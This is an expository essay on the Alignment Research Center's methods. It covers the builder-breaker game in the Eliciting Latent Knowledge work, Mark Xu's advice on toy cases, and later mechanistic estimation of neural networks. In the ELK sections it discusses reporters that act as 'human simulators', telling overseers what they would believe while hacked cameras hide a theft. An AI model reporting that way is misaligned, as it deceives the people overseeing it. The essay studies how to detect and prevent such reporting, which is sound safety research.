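The builder practises making proposals specific enough for someone to find a counterexample. Nobody can test "reward honesty" until they know which answers get a reward and what else training could produce. A proposal to penalise the reporter for all the computation behind the values it reads is specific enough for the breaker to attack. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center wrote that it could describe a failure for every training strategy it had thought of so far. Yet the 2021 report ends with several approaches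 that have no clear counterexamples. Christiano and colleagues describe these as less concrete than the ones they broke, so they may have survived only because nobody has specified them well enough to attack.

The breaker practises finding the simplest case that defeats a whole class of proposals. The breaker assumes the AI assistants are honest and shows that the proposal still fails. If the breaker had objected that the assistants might lie, the builder could have spent months designing more honest ones without fixing the problem. The breaker also doesn't ask how the builder measures complexity, because a sufficiently large predictor defeats essentially every measure.

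Both players can leave things vague, as a mathematician might leave a proof informal, provided they could make them precise if asked. If a breaker tries to make a counterexample precise and can't, they have trusted their intuition too far.

The report gives less practice in defending a proposal. Some of the builder's possible challenges appear only in footnotes. For example, the builder could name an important property of human learning that a Bayes net lacks, and demand a test case that includes it. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this would change the result, but they don't work through the exchange. Someone who learned only from the main text might think that the breaker always wins.

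### What the rounds leave out

The players assume that people never make the labelling mistakes that favour the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues set these mistakes aside because training could produce the human simulator even with perfect data. A method that favoured the honest reporter should also tolerate a few errors. For example, if training needed only 10,000 examples, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be acceptable.

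They also mostly ignore predictors that themselves learn. Such a predictor might train a smaller model to help it with one part of a scene, and people would then have to elicit the smaller model's latent knowledge too. Christiano and colleagues thought this might be easy once they had solved ontology identification, or might be most of the problem. They couldn't say whether ontology identification was 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

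"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also doesn't define what it means for a model to "know" something. The researchers rely on human judgement, which they think is good enough as long as every proposal fails in obvious cases. The lack of a definition would become a problem if a proposal failed only in cases where people disagreed about what the model knew.

A proposal that loses the game may still be useful. Christiano and colleagues say that if someone gave them a powerful AI with little time to prepare, they would train many reporters with different penalties and kinds of data. They would treat a plan as dangerous if any reporter warned of tampering. This would fail if every reporter made the same mistake, but it would let them use several penalties that the breaker had defeated.

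Christiano and colleagues chose fairly simple proposals to explain the problem and demonstrate their method, so the report doesn't show a typical day's research either. They were more excited about the vaguer approaches at the end of the report, especially one that would examine *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that ELK could be solved in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

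In *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* (2022), Mark Xu, who co-wrote the report, calls most of its proposals "potshots", meaning attempts to solve the real problem directly before working through simpler cases. He thinks they were worth making because the problem might have been easy, and there was a real chance that one would work. When none did, the team came away with a much better sense of what made the problem hard.

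But Xu says researchers should usually work more precisely than this. He recommends writing out a potshot and its counterexample in full even when the details probably won't change the result. He also warns against throwing out an algorithm because it seems "intuitively broken", and says researchers should keep working until they can say exactly why it fails.

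## How a vague failure is turned into a small exact case

Xu explains how to work that precisely in the rest of *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*. It is the fullest written account of the method, and Xu writes that most of it came from long conversations with Christiano. In its earlier descriptions, ARC told readers to propose algorithms and look for counterexamples but gave little detail about the steps in between.

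Xu thinks a theorist works much as an experimenter does, though he thinks many people imagine someone sitting in a room until they have a brilliant insight. The theorist explores examples, develops a hunch, states it as a hypothesis and tests it against more examples. These examples are thought experiments, toy cases and calculations instead of measurements. Xu accepts that this makes good feedback harder to get, but he thinks a theorist can get enough of it to make steady progress.

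Suppose a researcher wants an algorithm that does one task in many situations, such as getting honest answers from an AI system whatever its inner workings look like. Xu tries to develop an intuition about what should happen in each situation. Once the intuition is exact enough and covers every situation in the same way, he can write down the rules he has been using in his head, and they are the algorithm. He divides the work into four modes:

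1. Decide what should happen in real cases.
2. Work out what that means in cases simple enough to do by hand.
3. State a general algorithm that does the right thing in the simple cases.
4. Look for cases where the algorithm does something unwanted.

A researcher who finds such a case usually goes back to the simple cases with a better idea of what they want. In practice, Xu works in all four modes at once and only the emphasis changes, and he commonly spends a day or two mostly in one. He would start to worry after about three days on a single step, because he would be missing the feedback that comes from switching.

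### Starting from real cases

Xu begins by "solving" the task by hand. He picks a situation and asks what doing the task well would look like there. For ELK, the team asked what should happen if the AI modelled the world as a low-level physics simulation, or if it reasoned with logical sentences and rules of inference. He also suggests stranger cases, such as a predictor that turns out to be the chess program Stockfish.

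He then tries to make his answer more specific, if possible by writing it in pseudocode, a half-formal outline of a program. He says vague thinking often hides structure that the algorithm will need. If he thinks an outcome is bad, he tries to tell a story in which it leads to harm, for example one that begins with a tampered sensor and ends with murder. If he thinks an outcome is good, he tries to list the assumptions that would make it so. He also asks what he would want if something strange were happening, such as subtle manipulation.

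He also asks whether some situation contains only part of the difficulty, so that he can handle that part separately. The team isolated ontology identification in this way.

He needs exact answers in only a handful of cases, which he uses to judge whether an algorithm has succeeded. He can be very unsure about the rest, though he often finds it worth writing down a rough hope for the confusing ones. He writes that the Game of Life example in the ELK report was "a small breakthrough" because the team knew from it very precisely what they wanted in at least one case.

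Real cases are usually too complicated to analyze further once the obvious attempts to break an algorithm have failed. A breaker can still reject the algorithm with a story about how it could fail, but Xu admits, as Shah had found, that deciding which stories are plausible takes a lot of judgement. With a small exact case, a newcomer can check the answer for themselves.

### Two cameras and a diamond

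To make a toy case, Xu simplifies a real situation until he can specify every detail, and then asks what he would want to happen in it. The case doesn't have to look realistic. In a reply collected in *All of Mark Xu's Comments + Replies*, he says that ARC doesn't think real people are likely to reason with Bayes nets, but assumed they do because that gave ARC a case where it had a good sense of what a solution to ELK should look like.

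To shrink a problem, *How To Choose A Subproblem* suggests taking the simplest case the researcher doesn't already understand. Someone working on cumulant propagation, for example, could deal only with averages and ignore the other summary statistics. Someone who wants to prove that a computer can do a task in about *N*² steps could first check that it doesn't need exponentially many. Another way to shrink a problem is to replace a complicated kind of network with a simpler one.

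Xu's own example is a Boolean circuit, in which every quantity is either true or false. Let *d* be true if the diamond is there. Let *hx* and *hy* be true if someone has hacked camera *x* or camera *y* to show a diamond. Each camera then shows a diamond if there is one or if someone has hacked it:

x = d OR hx

y = d OR hy

The researcher has to say which formula an honest reporter should use when the owner asks whether the diamond is there. Xu thinks *d* is clearly a good direct translator and "*x* AND *y*" is a bad one. A line of algebra shows what is wrong with it:

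x AND y = (d OR hx) AND (d OR hy) = d OR (hx AND hy)

The formula gives the wrong answer only when the diamond is gone and someone has hacked both cameras. A person watching both screens would make the same mistake, so the formula is a tiny human simulator.

Xu also asks whether "*d* AND NOT *hx* AND NOT *hy*" would be acceptable, and leaves the question open. This more cautious formula gives "yes" only if the diamond is there and nobody has touched either camera.

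| Diamond | Hacked cameras | d | x AND y | d AND NOT hx AND NOT hy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| There | One or both | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| Gone | None | No | No | No |
| Gone | One | No | No | No |
| Gone | Both | No | **Yes** | No |

Some made-up numbers show how much the errors matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone has hacked any given camera, whether or not the diamond is there. If the two hacks are independent, "*x* AND *y*" is wrong in 10% × 10% = 1% of the cases in which the diamond is gone. If anyone who hacks one camera always hacks the other, it is wrong in 10% of them. For a correlation ρ between these extremes, the error rate is

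0.01 + 0.09ρ

which gives 5.5% when ρ is 0.5. An owner who wrongly assumed that the hacks were independent could underestimate the risk by a factor of ten.

The cautious formula never misses a theft, but it sometimes gives "no" when the diamond is safe. With independent hacks, this happens in 19% of the cases in which the diamond is safe, because that is the chance that someone has hacked at least one camera. With perfectly correlated hacks, it happens in 10%. ARC wanted a reporter that answers simple questions truthfully, so these false answers are a problem even though an owner might be happy to reject some good plans to avoid ever accepting a theft.

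The circuit also reproduces the training problem from the SmartVault. If nobody hacks a camera in the training scenes, all three formulas reduce to *d* and get a perfect score. Scenes with a hacked camera and a real diamond would rule out the cautious formula, because humans would label them "yes". Only a scene with two hacked cameras and no diamond could distinguish *d* from "*x* AND *y*", but humans would label that scene incorrectly.

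Xu recommends checking such intuitions against each other. If he knows what he wants for *a* and for *b*, he looks for a local rule that tells him what he wants for "*a* AND *b*". Writing *f* for "what I want", one conjecture would be

f(a AND b) = f(a) AND f(b)

He can then write the same situation in two ways and see whether his rules give the same answer. For instance, "*a* AND *b*" means the same as "NOT (NOT *a* OR NOT *b*)" by one of De Morgan's laws. If his rules for AND, OR and NOT give different answers for the two forms, he has either made a mistake or begun to find an impossibility result.

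A check of this kind exposes a fault in the cautious formula. Suppose the reporter confirms a statement only when it is true and nobody has hacked a camera. After a hack, it would answer "no" to both "Is the diamond there?" and "Is the diamond gone?", although the natural rule for NOT would require opposite answers.

### When the circuit can't tell a diamond from a hack

Xu extends the example in several directions. Something might be blocking a camera, so he adds *ox* and *oy* for obstructions:

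x = (d AND NOT ox) OR hx

y = (d AND NOT oy) OR hy

He asks what the direct translator is now but doesn't answer. The obvious candidate is still *d*, but "*x* AND *y*" has become worse. If the diamond is there but something blocks an unhacked camera, that camera shows no diamond and the formula gives "no".

He also asks what to do if *d*, *hx* and *hy* are all outputs of a complicated circuit, so they are no longer independent. A thief who takes the diamond probably hacks the cameras too. In the extreme case, thieves hack both cameras exactly when they take the diamond, so *hx* and *hy* both equal "NOT *d*". Each camera then shows "*d* OR NOT *d*", which is always true, so the owner sees a diamond even after a theft. The cautious formula becomes "*d* AND *d* AND *d*", which is just *d*. A formula that gave false alarms in the original circuit is now always right, so the researcher can't judge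 a formula without knowing how its inputs are related.

Xu then makes the two hacks perfectly correlated. There is now a single hack, *h*, that affects both cameras:

x = d OR h

y = d OR h

Swapping *d* and *h* leaves the circuit unchanged, so an algorithm whose only input is the circuit cannot determine which one represents the diamond and has no basis for returning *d* rather than *h*. It could return a formula that treats them alike, such as "*d* OR *h*", but that is what the cameras show. It could also return "*d* AND *h*", which is true only if the diamond is there and someone has hacked the cameras.

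The original circuit didn't have this problem, because the diamond affected both cameras and each hack affected only one. As the correlation rises, the error rate of "*x* AND *y*" climbs steadily from 1% to 10%, which gives little warning that this difference is about to disappear. Occasional scenes with only one hacked camera still show that there are two separate hacks, until the correlation reaches 1 and no such scenes remain.

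When Xu has an argument that a toy case is impossible, he goes back to the real case instead of concluding that honest reporting is impossible. He asks whether he still thinks the real case can be solved. If he does, the toy case must lack some structure that the real one has. He compares this to NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. People often solve particular examples extremely quickly, so he asks what structure made those examples easy.

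He doesn't say what the camera circuit is missing. A real diamond has weight, and a real hack might leave traces in a camera's memory. A researcher could add a scale under the pedestal, but a thief who can fake two cameras might also be able to fake a scale. The researcher could instead assume that hacks are rarer than diamonds and have the algorithm pick the more common cause. A breaker would then describe a vault that is usually empty and has cameras that are usually hacked.

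### Stating an algorithm and breaking it

Next, Xu looks for a general algorithm that gets the simple cases right without a special rule for each one. He asks how he knew what he wanted in one case and whether the same reason applies to a very similar case. If two cases need different answers, he tries to describe a series of small changes that turns one into the other. He also asks whether a toy case could represent two real situations that need different answers. The circuit with a single hack is one such case, since either letter could stand for the diamond.

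The researcher also looks for a property that all his examples share and that the algorithm depends on. In machine learning, a complicated algorithm often does well only because linear regression, a very simple way of fitting data, would also do well and the algorithm imitates it. Similarly, an algorithm for the toy cases might succeed only because a plain preference for simple answers would solve every example he has tried.

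Xu says ELK examples of these later modes would take too much context to explain, so he gives none, but the camera circuit can show how they might work. Suppose a builder proposes that the reporter should find the hidden cause that affects every camera and report whether it is present. In the original circuit, this picks out *d*. The proposal relies on the diamond being the only thing that affects every camera, so the breaker can use the single hack *h*, which also affects every camera, as a counterexample. A third camera wouldn't help if the same hack affected it too.

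The breaker could have objected at the start that a clever hacker might fool the system. This is true, but the builder wouldn't have learned from it which assumption had failed.

Sometimes a researcher discovers that they have been using different rules for different cases. Xu says they can draw an exact boundary and split the problem in two, look for a way in which the rules are really the same, or go back to the examples until their intuition improves. He generally thinks that if someone can intuitively solve every case, their intuition must be reliably running some algorithm, which they can extract. This seems optimistic, because people reliably recognise their friends' faces but can't write down how. Researchers can also test their intuition only on the cases they have thought of.

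Xu writes that finding a failure is generally much easier than the other modes, because by then the researcher has an exact algorithm and knows exactly what they want from it. He asks whether the algorithm fails in a similar real case. If it does, he tries to turn that vague failure story into an exact counterexample by building a simplified model of the case that also breaks the algorithm.

Being more exact about the goal also helps. Xu's example is a sorting algorithm that has to use fewer than 2*n* log₂ *n* comparisons on a list of *n* items. He suggests trying it on the list [4, 2, 1, 3] and counting the comparisons. The limit for four items is 16, so this list would catch only a very wasteful algorithm. An algorithm that compares every pair of items once makes 6 comparisons and passes. But because the limit is exact, anyone can work out that this algorithm first fails at 18 items, where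 it makes 153 comparisons and the limit is about 150. A requirement of "O(*n* log *n*)" is harder to test because it allows any constant multiple of *n* log *n*, but Xu says it is still much easier to test than "fast enough".

### Dogs, theta functions and weekly progress

Xu thinks being specific and concrete is the most important thing in research, especially in theory. Many people try to be concrete by choosing an everyday example, such as a set of animal pictures, some of which show dogs, but this description leaves out the complicated structure of real pictures.

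He would rather define a "dog" mathematically. He starts with 1,000 numbers drawn from a multivariate Gaussian distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve, with an average of zero and a covariance matrix, Σ, that describes how the numbers vary together. He keeps only the sign of each number, writing 1 if it is positive. The sequence is a "dog" if its first 50 entries are all 1.

This is a crude stand-in for a dog, but a researcher can calculate with it. The chance of a dog is 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵, if the numbers are independent, and one in two if the first 50 always have the same sign. As with the hacked cameras, the answer depends on the correlations, and here the researcher has to state them. Xu adds that the researcher should keep in mind what the example is meant to represent.

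Exact cases can lead to long and tedious calculations, and Xu often advises working through them. He quotes the mathematician Paul Halmos on John von Neumann, who sometimes ran into an ugly infinite series while looking for a counterexample. Many mathematicians would have started over with a different counterexample, but von Neumann cheerfully recognised a theta function and continued the calculation.

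Before starting a calculation, though, Xu asks what he hopes to learn from it. He thinks unguided exploration is seldom very useful, and that this question helps him drop ideas that are fun but lead nowhere. He also tries hard to avoid anything that "smells like philosophy", but accepts that it is sometimes necessary. When he has several possible next steps, he usually tries a little of each before going deep into one. Ideas from one direction often help with another, and he spends less time in dead ends. This approach doesn't fit easily with von Neumann's example, and a newcomer would still have to judge which calculations deserve that much courage.

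Over days and weeks, he expects to be able to point to "units of progress", meaning particular algorithms or examples that bring him closer to the goal. A feeling of understanding more doesn't count unless he can tie it to one of these. After about nine months on ELK, Xu described the team as still building an "example-counterexample graph" and hoping to find an example with no counterexample. He took this as a sign of rapid progress. But a graph like this can keep growing without ever reaching such an example, so steadily adding to it doesn't guarantee that the research is getting closer to its goal.

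Units of progress probably also help with supervision, because an adviser can check a circuit or a broken algorithm in an afternoon but can't easily check whether someone's intuition has improved. Xu doesn't make this argument.

He quotes the mathematician Terence Tao to show that mathematicians also make progress by repeated failure. In Tao's account, they solve a toy version of a major problem, extend the method to a few more cases, and realise that it depends on some special property. Then they find counterexamples without that property and start again with the simplest one, perhaps borrowing a method from another field. Eventually they have several partial methods, which they combine until only one key conjecture remains. This often takes several people years or decades, and many of the steps are themselves significant papers.

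Tao's mathematicians know from the start what they are trying to prove. But ARC's researchers often don't have an exact statement of their problem, so they need Xu's first two modes to find out what would count as a solution.

### Would Darwin have boarded the *Beagle*?

One reader of *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* replied that some of its advice seems to rule out important scientific discoveries. Charles Darwin spent five years on the *Beagle* as a naturalist, "basically just for fun", and noticed that animals changed slightly from one part of a continent to the next, which led him towards natural selection. Michael Faraday did many of his experiments on electricity because they seemed interesting, and James Clerk Maxwell later built on them. The commenter doubted that either man would have passed Xu's test of asking what he hoped to learn.

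The commenter also objected to the idea of weekly progress. After Darwin realised that species change, he spent about a year and a half trying to work out why, with little to show for most of that time. A few months in, he saw that breeders change animals by choosing which ones to breed. He then read, wrote and talked to breeders for about another year before he saw how nature could make a similar selection.

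The commenter also quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said that great ideas are fragile and often sound bad at first. A breaker working down the hall could lead the builder to abandon such an idea before it develops. Xu warns against dropping an algorithm that only seems broken, which gives some protection, but less to an idea that is still too vague to be an algorithm.

Xu had already written at the top of the post that it describes one way of thinking about one kind of research, and that there are other productive ways and kinds. He also claimed only that unguided exploration is "seldom" useful. The commenter acknowledged these limits but worried that readers would forget them by the end and take the post as general advice for theoretical work on alignment. The commenter thought this advice would discourage the exploratory work that alignment most lacked.

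The historical examples don't show how often exploration works, because the commenter chose people who succeeded. Darwin and Faraday were also studying the real world, where they could find things they hadn't thought of. A theorist exploring toy cases of their own making has fewer chances to do that, which makes aimless exploration less promising for ARC.

Some evidence on the wider question comes from computer simulations led by the cognitive scientist Marina Dubova and described in the Santa Fe Institute's post *reassessing the scientific method*. Simulated scientists who chose experiments at random arrived at better theories than those who tried to confirm a theory, falsify one or settle a disagreement between two. According to *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (2022), this was because experiments chosen with a theory in mind produced less varied data, which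 were easier to explain. The simulated scientists thought they were doing well when they had misunderstood the world they were studying. One caution in the post is that a model like this has many specific parameters.

Trying to falsify a theory is close to what a breaker does, but the simulated scientists needed an accurate picture of a whole world. A breaker needs only one case in which the algorithm fails, however unusual. The simulation result seems more relevant to choosing toy cases. If a researcher picks only cases that suit the current idea, the algorithm may handle all of them and still fail on real networks.

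Xu doesn't seem to have answered the objection. The original thread has only six comments, and he doesn't discuss Darwin or Faraday there or in his collected replies. He also didn't answer a question about whether "days and weeks" is the right timescale for other fields. Under the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, a reader with a background in social science complained that much of the advice was about mathematics and engineering. Only one reply in the original thread looks like Xu's, and it thanks a reader for correcting the spelling of Tao's first name and changing "*x* OR *y*" to "*x* AND *y*" in the camera example.

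## The same practice in ARC's work on estimating neural networks, 2022 to 2026

A researcher can check a counterexample in the camera circuit by filling in a table, and in ARC's later work by comparing two numbers. The builder proposes a way to calculate a neural network's average output from its weights, without running the network. If the calculation gives 7 and the true average is 15, the method has failed on that network, and researchers don't have to judge whether a story about how it might fail is plausible.

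Anyone can estimate a network's average output by running it on many random inputs and averaging the results. To be useful to ARC, the builder's mechanistic estimate must also be at least as accurate as this sampling method for the same amount of computing.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* includes a proposed estimator that Christiano and colleagues consider extremely unreasonable. It guesses the midpoint between the best upper and lower bounds that anyone has proved for a quantity. Suppose *A* and *B* are each 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. Then *AB*, *A*(1 − *B*), (1 − *A*)*B* and (1 − *A*)(1 − *B*) each lie between 0 and 1, so the estimator guesses ½ for each, which adds up to 2. The true total is 1, because exactly one of the four products is 1 and the others are 0. Treating *A* and *B* as independent fair coin flips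 gives ¼ for each, which adds up to 1.

Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator should have, but knew of no estimator with all six. One property is that the estimate of a sum should equal the sum of the estimates. Another is that once someone has proved that a quantity can't be negative, its estimate shouldn't be negative.

### From means to cumulants

Appendix D of the paper covers a toy case, a circuit that only adds and multiplies. Its inputs are independent random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

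The simplest proposal, **mean propagation**, keeps track of one number for each step of the circuit, its estimated average. To add two quantities, it adds their averages, which is always correct. To multiply them, it multiplies their averages, which is correct only if they are uncorrelated. The paper's example is

(z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂)

The first bracket averages 0 and the second averages 1, so mean propagation gives 0. The true average is 1, because *z*₂ appears in both brackets and its square averages 1.

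**Covariance propagation** repairs this by also tracking how each pair of quantities varies together:

E[XY] = E[X] E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

The two brackets share *z*₂ and have a covariance of 1, so the estimate becomes 0 × 1 + 1 = 1.

But to update its covariances after a multiplication, the method needs a measure of how three quantities vary together. It has only tracked pairs, so it assumes that the three follow a joint bell curve. A small example, worked here for illustration, shows the error this can cause. Multiplying one input *z* up to *z*⁶ should give an average of 15. The method correctly gives *z*² an average of 1 and a variance of 2, and *z*⁴ an average of 3. To multiply *z*⁴ by *z*², it also needs their covariance, which is 12, but the bell-curve assumption gives 4. The estimate is therefore 3 × 1 + 4 = 7.

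The missing 8 is the third **cumulant** of *z*². Cumulants are summary statistics. The first-order ones are averages, and the second-order ones are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third order and above are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. The distribution of *z*² is far from a bell curve because *z*² is never negative. Adding the third cumulant to the estimate gives 7 + 8 = 15.

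**Cumulant propagation** extends the method by tracking cumulants up to a chosen order *K*. Each extra order removes some errors but takes more computation. For example, a circuit with 256 quantities has 256² = 65,536 ordered pairs and about 17 million ordered triples.

### A square with a negative average

To save time, the builder might track only the covariances that matter and treat the rest as zero. In Appendix D, a heuristic argument can specify which covariances to track. Christiano and colleagues report that this version can estimate that the square of a real number has a negative average, which is impossible.

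They give the failure in general terms, but it takes only three quantities to produce one. Suppose that *a*, *b* and *c* are copies of the same input *z*, and that the argument lists the pairs (*a*, *b*) and (*a*, *c*) but leaves out (*b*, *c*). Let *f* = *b* + *c* − *a*. Since *f* is really just *z*, the true average of *f*² is 1. The method adds three variances of 1, adds nothing for the pair it ignores, and subtracts twice the covariance for each of the other two pairs:

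1 + 1 + 1 + 0 − 2 − 2 = −1

Tracking the third pair fixes this example, but the method was supposed to save time by leaving pairs out. Replacing every negative estimate with zero would also prevent the impossible result, but the estimate for *f*² would then no longer equal the sum of the estimates for its parts, which breaks another of the six properties.

In 2022 Christiano and colleagues called finding a better algorithm their current research priority for formalizing the presumption of independence. ARC's 2023 hiring notice offered applicants the difficulties in an appendix to the 2022 paper as a sample problem. The problem suits newcomers well because they can find a counterexample by hand and check why the obvious repairs fail.

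### Sampling as the standard

Christiano and colleagues couldn't say exactly how good covariance propagation was. It often gave reasonable answers for small random circuits and shallow networks, but they could easily construct circuits where it did worse than guessing. A breaker could always find a counterexample, and nobody had agreed on what the builder's algorithm needed to achieve.

In 2025 ARC made matching random sampling the benchmark for its estimation methods. Eric Neyman and his colleagues at ARC wrote that they previously had no particular benchmark for deciding when a method was good enough. Sampling provides one for any network. With *N* random inputs, its expected squared error is the variance of the network's output divided by *N*, so each extra decimal place of accuracy requires a hundred times as many runs.

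The standard would be trivial to meet if the builder could use sampling too, so the estimate has to be mechanistic. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but roughly, the estimator may never assume that behaviour it hasn't examined resembles behaviour it has. Suppose that mean propagation gives an average of 0 for a network with *n*-bit inputs, and the estimator then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate 1. A mechanistic estimator can use these results to correct its estimate only for those 100 inputs, so it gives 100/2ⁿ, which is practically zero. Changing the estimate for the other inputs would require a reason based on the network's structure.

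Under this standard, an algorithm can also fail by being slow. ARC's first problem was to estimate the chance that a random direction lies on the right side of *k* random planes at once. The researchers built a polynomial approximation by adding one plane at a time. The straightforward method takes time proportional to the square of the number of samples it has to match, so matching a million samples would take roughly a trillion steps. The researchers reduced this time by writing the polynomials in a different basis.

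ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) shows that a toy case can also be too easy. The permanent of a matrix is a sum of products that is very slow to compute exactly. In 2025, ARC listed permanents of random matrices with entries of 1 and −1 among the problems it had solved. The 2026 post explains that matching sampling is trivial for these matrices because the terms in the sum are pairwise uncorrelated. The researchers switched to entries of 0 and 1, where their method does not yet match sampling.

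### A neuron paired with itself

ARC's clearest success so far is with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, consider MLPs with random weights, as they are before any training. They estimate the average output like this:

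1. Start with the inputs, which have averages of 0, variances of 1, and no other cumulants.
2. Apply a layer's weights to the cumulants. The formula for this is exact.
3. Apply the activation function, usually ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. This step needs an approximation.
4. Repeat for each layer, then read off the average of the output.

The first attempt at step 3 contains an error that a breaker can put a number on. If two neurons have inputs that follow a joint bell curve, a known series gives the covariance of their outputs. For ReLU, with inputs that each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and a covariance of *c* between them, the series is

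c/4 + c²/(4π) + c⁴/(48π) + …

A computer can only compute finitely many terms, so suppose it stops after two. The numbers in this table are illustrative, calculated for a network with 256 neurons per layer, where the covariance between two different neurons is typically around 1/√256 = 1/16.

| Pair of neurons | c | First two terms | Full series | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two different neurons | 1/16 | 0.01593585 | 0.01593595 | 0.0000001 |
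| A neuron and itself | 1 | 0.330 | 0.341 | 0.011 |

The cut causes almost no error in the estimated covariance of two different neurons, but it makes the estimate of a neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself, about 3% too low. In a network four times as wide, *c* for different neurons falls to 1/32 and the error in their covariance becomes 16 times smaller, while the error in the variance does not change.

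One bad entry per neuron matters even among thousands of good ones, because the errors add up in the next layer. Each neuron there takes a weighted sum of 256 outputs, and each squared weight averages 2/256. The 256 errors of 0.0113 therefore add about 0.0225 to the error in that neuron's variance. With 1,024 neurons there are four times as many errors, each with a quarter of the weight, so the total is the same. The average output of a ReLU depends on the variance of its input, so the error soon affects the quantity the researcher wants.

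Wu and colleagues repair this by treating repeated neurons separately. They approximate the *powers* of the activation function as well as the function itself. For ReLU, the square of the output averages exactly ½, because half the inputs are negative and give 0. The average output is 0.399, so the variance is

0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341

This is the right answer, and it doesn't involve the series at all.

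The same idea works at higher orders. A third-order cumulant may contain one neuron twice and another once. Wu and colleagues replace the repeated neuron by its square, which gives a **power cumulant** that lists each neuron only once. They can then recover the ordinary cumulant:

κ[X, X, Y] = κ[X², Y] − 2 κ[X] κ[X, Y]

They keep the low-compute approximation for different neurons, where it works. Xu recommends this kind of split when two types of case need different rules.

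A second repair deals with odd values of *K*. An algorithm with *K* = 1 tracks only averages. In the first layer these are all 0, and a ReLU outputs 0 when its input is 0, so the algorithm estimates an average output of 0, although the true average is well above that. Wu and colleagues add one number, the total of all the variances, which the algorithm uses to estimate how much a typical input varies. For larger odd *K*, they add a similar total from the next order up.

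They then removed both repairs to test whether they mattered. The squared error had fallen roughly as 1/*n*ᴷ as the width *n* grew, but without the repairs it levelled off, as their analysis had predicted. This is unusually good evidence for a counterexample, because they identified the fault by calculation and then measured its effect on the error by experiment.

### Seven orders of magnitude

The repaired algorithm roughly matches sampling. To beat it, Wu and colleagues store the largest table of cumulants in a compressed form, which reduces the cost without changing the answer. They prove that, for a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, the time needed for a mean squared error of ε² grows like this:

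| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | n²/ε² |
| Best cumulant propagation | n/ε² |

The second method needs less computation by a factor of the width *n*, ignoring constants, when ε² is at most about 1/*n*². For a coarser estimate, the theorem guarantees only that the algorithm needs no more computation than sampling.

ReLU isn't a polynomial, and a theorem about very wide networks doesn't show what happens at any particular width, so Wu and colleagues also ran experiments. They compared each estimate with an average over about 17 billion (2³⁴) samples. With 4 hidden layers and a width of 256, their algorithms beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computing, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. With 2 hidden layers, the advantage was a factor of about 1,000.

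The algorithms do worse on deeper networks. With 8 hidden layers, they fell behind sampling once *K* reached 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most a constant times (*L*/*n*)ᴷ for *L* layers. If so, doubling the depth could make the error 16 times larger at *K* = 4, while the error of sampling would stay the same. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic estimate can keep up with sampling as the number of layers grows without limit. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) adds that the algorithms often do worse than sampling when compared by running time. The comparisons count arithmetic operations instead, and ARC did not seriously try to make its code run fast.

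The results for rare events are more relevant to ARC's reason for doing this work. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation with a test of whether its input was above 3, so the average output became the probability of passing the test. Cumulant propagation estimated probabilities around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using about as much compute as 5,695 samples. With that much compute, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero at such low probabilities.

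*ARC's research agenda*, an outside critique, treats this work on random networks as the agenda's one concrete result. In 2026, ARC announced that it had started a contest with the competition platform AIcrowd, in which outsiders try to improve on its algorithms for these networks.

### What training changes

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network starts out with random weights. The inductive step is to update the estimate each time training changes the weights. The researchers still need a method for this step, which they expect to be much harder.

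Cumulant propagation assumes that the low-order cumulants are the important ones, and training can make this false. For example, suppose ten signals are each 1 or −1. Nine are independent coin flips, and the tenth is the product of the other nine. Any nine of the ten are independent, so every cumulant up to ninth order that would reveal a connection between them is zero. The product of all ten is always 1, but an estimator that stops at ninth order would estimate its average as 0. Random weights would be very unlikely to produce such an arrangement, but training might if the arrangement helped the network do its task.

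Tracking everything up to tenth order is impractical because a layer of 256 neurons would need a table with about 10²⁴ entries. Someone who knew about the connection could fix the estimate by pointing to a single entry. ARC calls this kind of help "advice" and thinks estimating trained networks will require it. ARC was already working on a network with one very wide hidden layer and a trained second layer, where it doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work. The advice for that network would be a set of tables describing the polynomial that the network approximates.

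ARC released the tiny trained networks of AlgZoo in January 2026 so that others could try their methods on them. The networks that the Alignment Research Center studied most receive a list of numbers and have to find the position of the second largest:

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | ARC's mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but 1 in 13,000 | Much cheaper than sampling |
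| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly as good as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that matches sampling |

For the smallest network, the researchers divided the inputs into six regions and worked out what the network does in each. In two regions, the network compares the numbers using two coefficients that should be equal but differ by about 1 part in 2¹¹, so it gets a thin wedge of inputs wrong. The size of the wedge gives an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or 1 in 13,000. Calculating the rate this way took a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

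Checking every region doesn't scale, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. In the 432-parameter network, the researchers found neurons that track the largest number so far, or the largest with one position left out. They understood these neurons well enough to build by hand a network that was right 99% of the time. But they failed by ARC's own measure, because they couldn't explain most of the other neurons or turn what they knew into a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy.

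An estimate for a single network could be close by chance, so the team adds random noise to the weights and checks the average error over many noisy versions. ARC says doing as well as sampling on the 432-parameter network would be a major research breakthrough.

### A conjecture that goes through the same process

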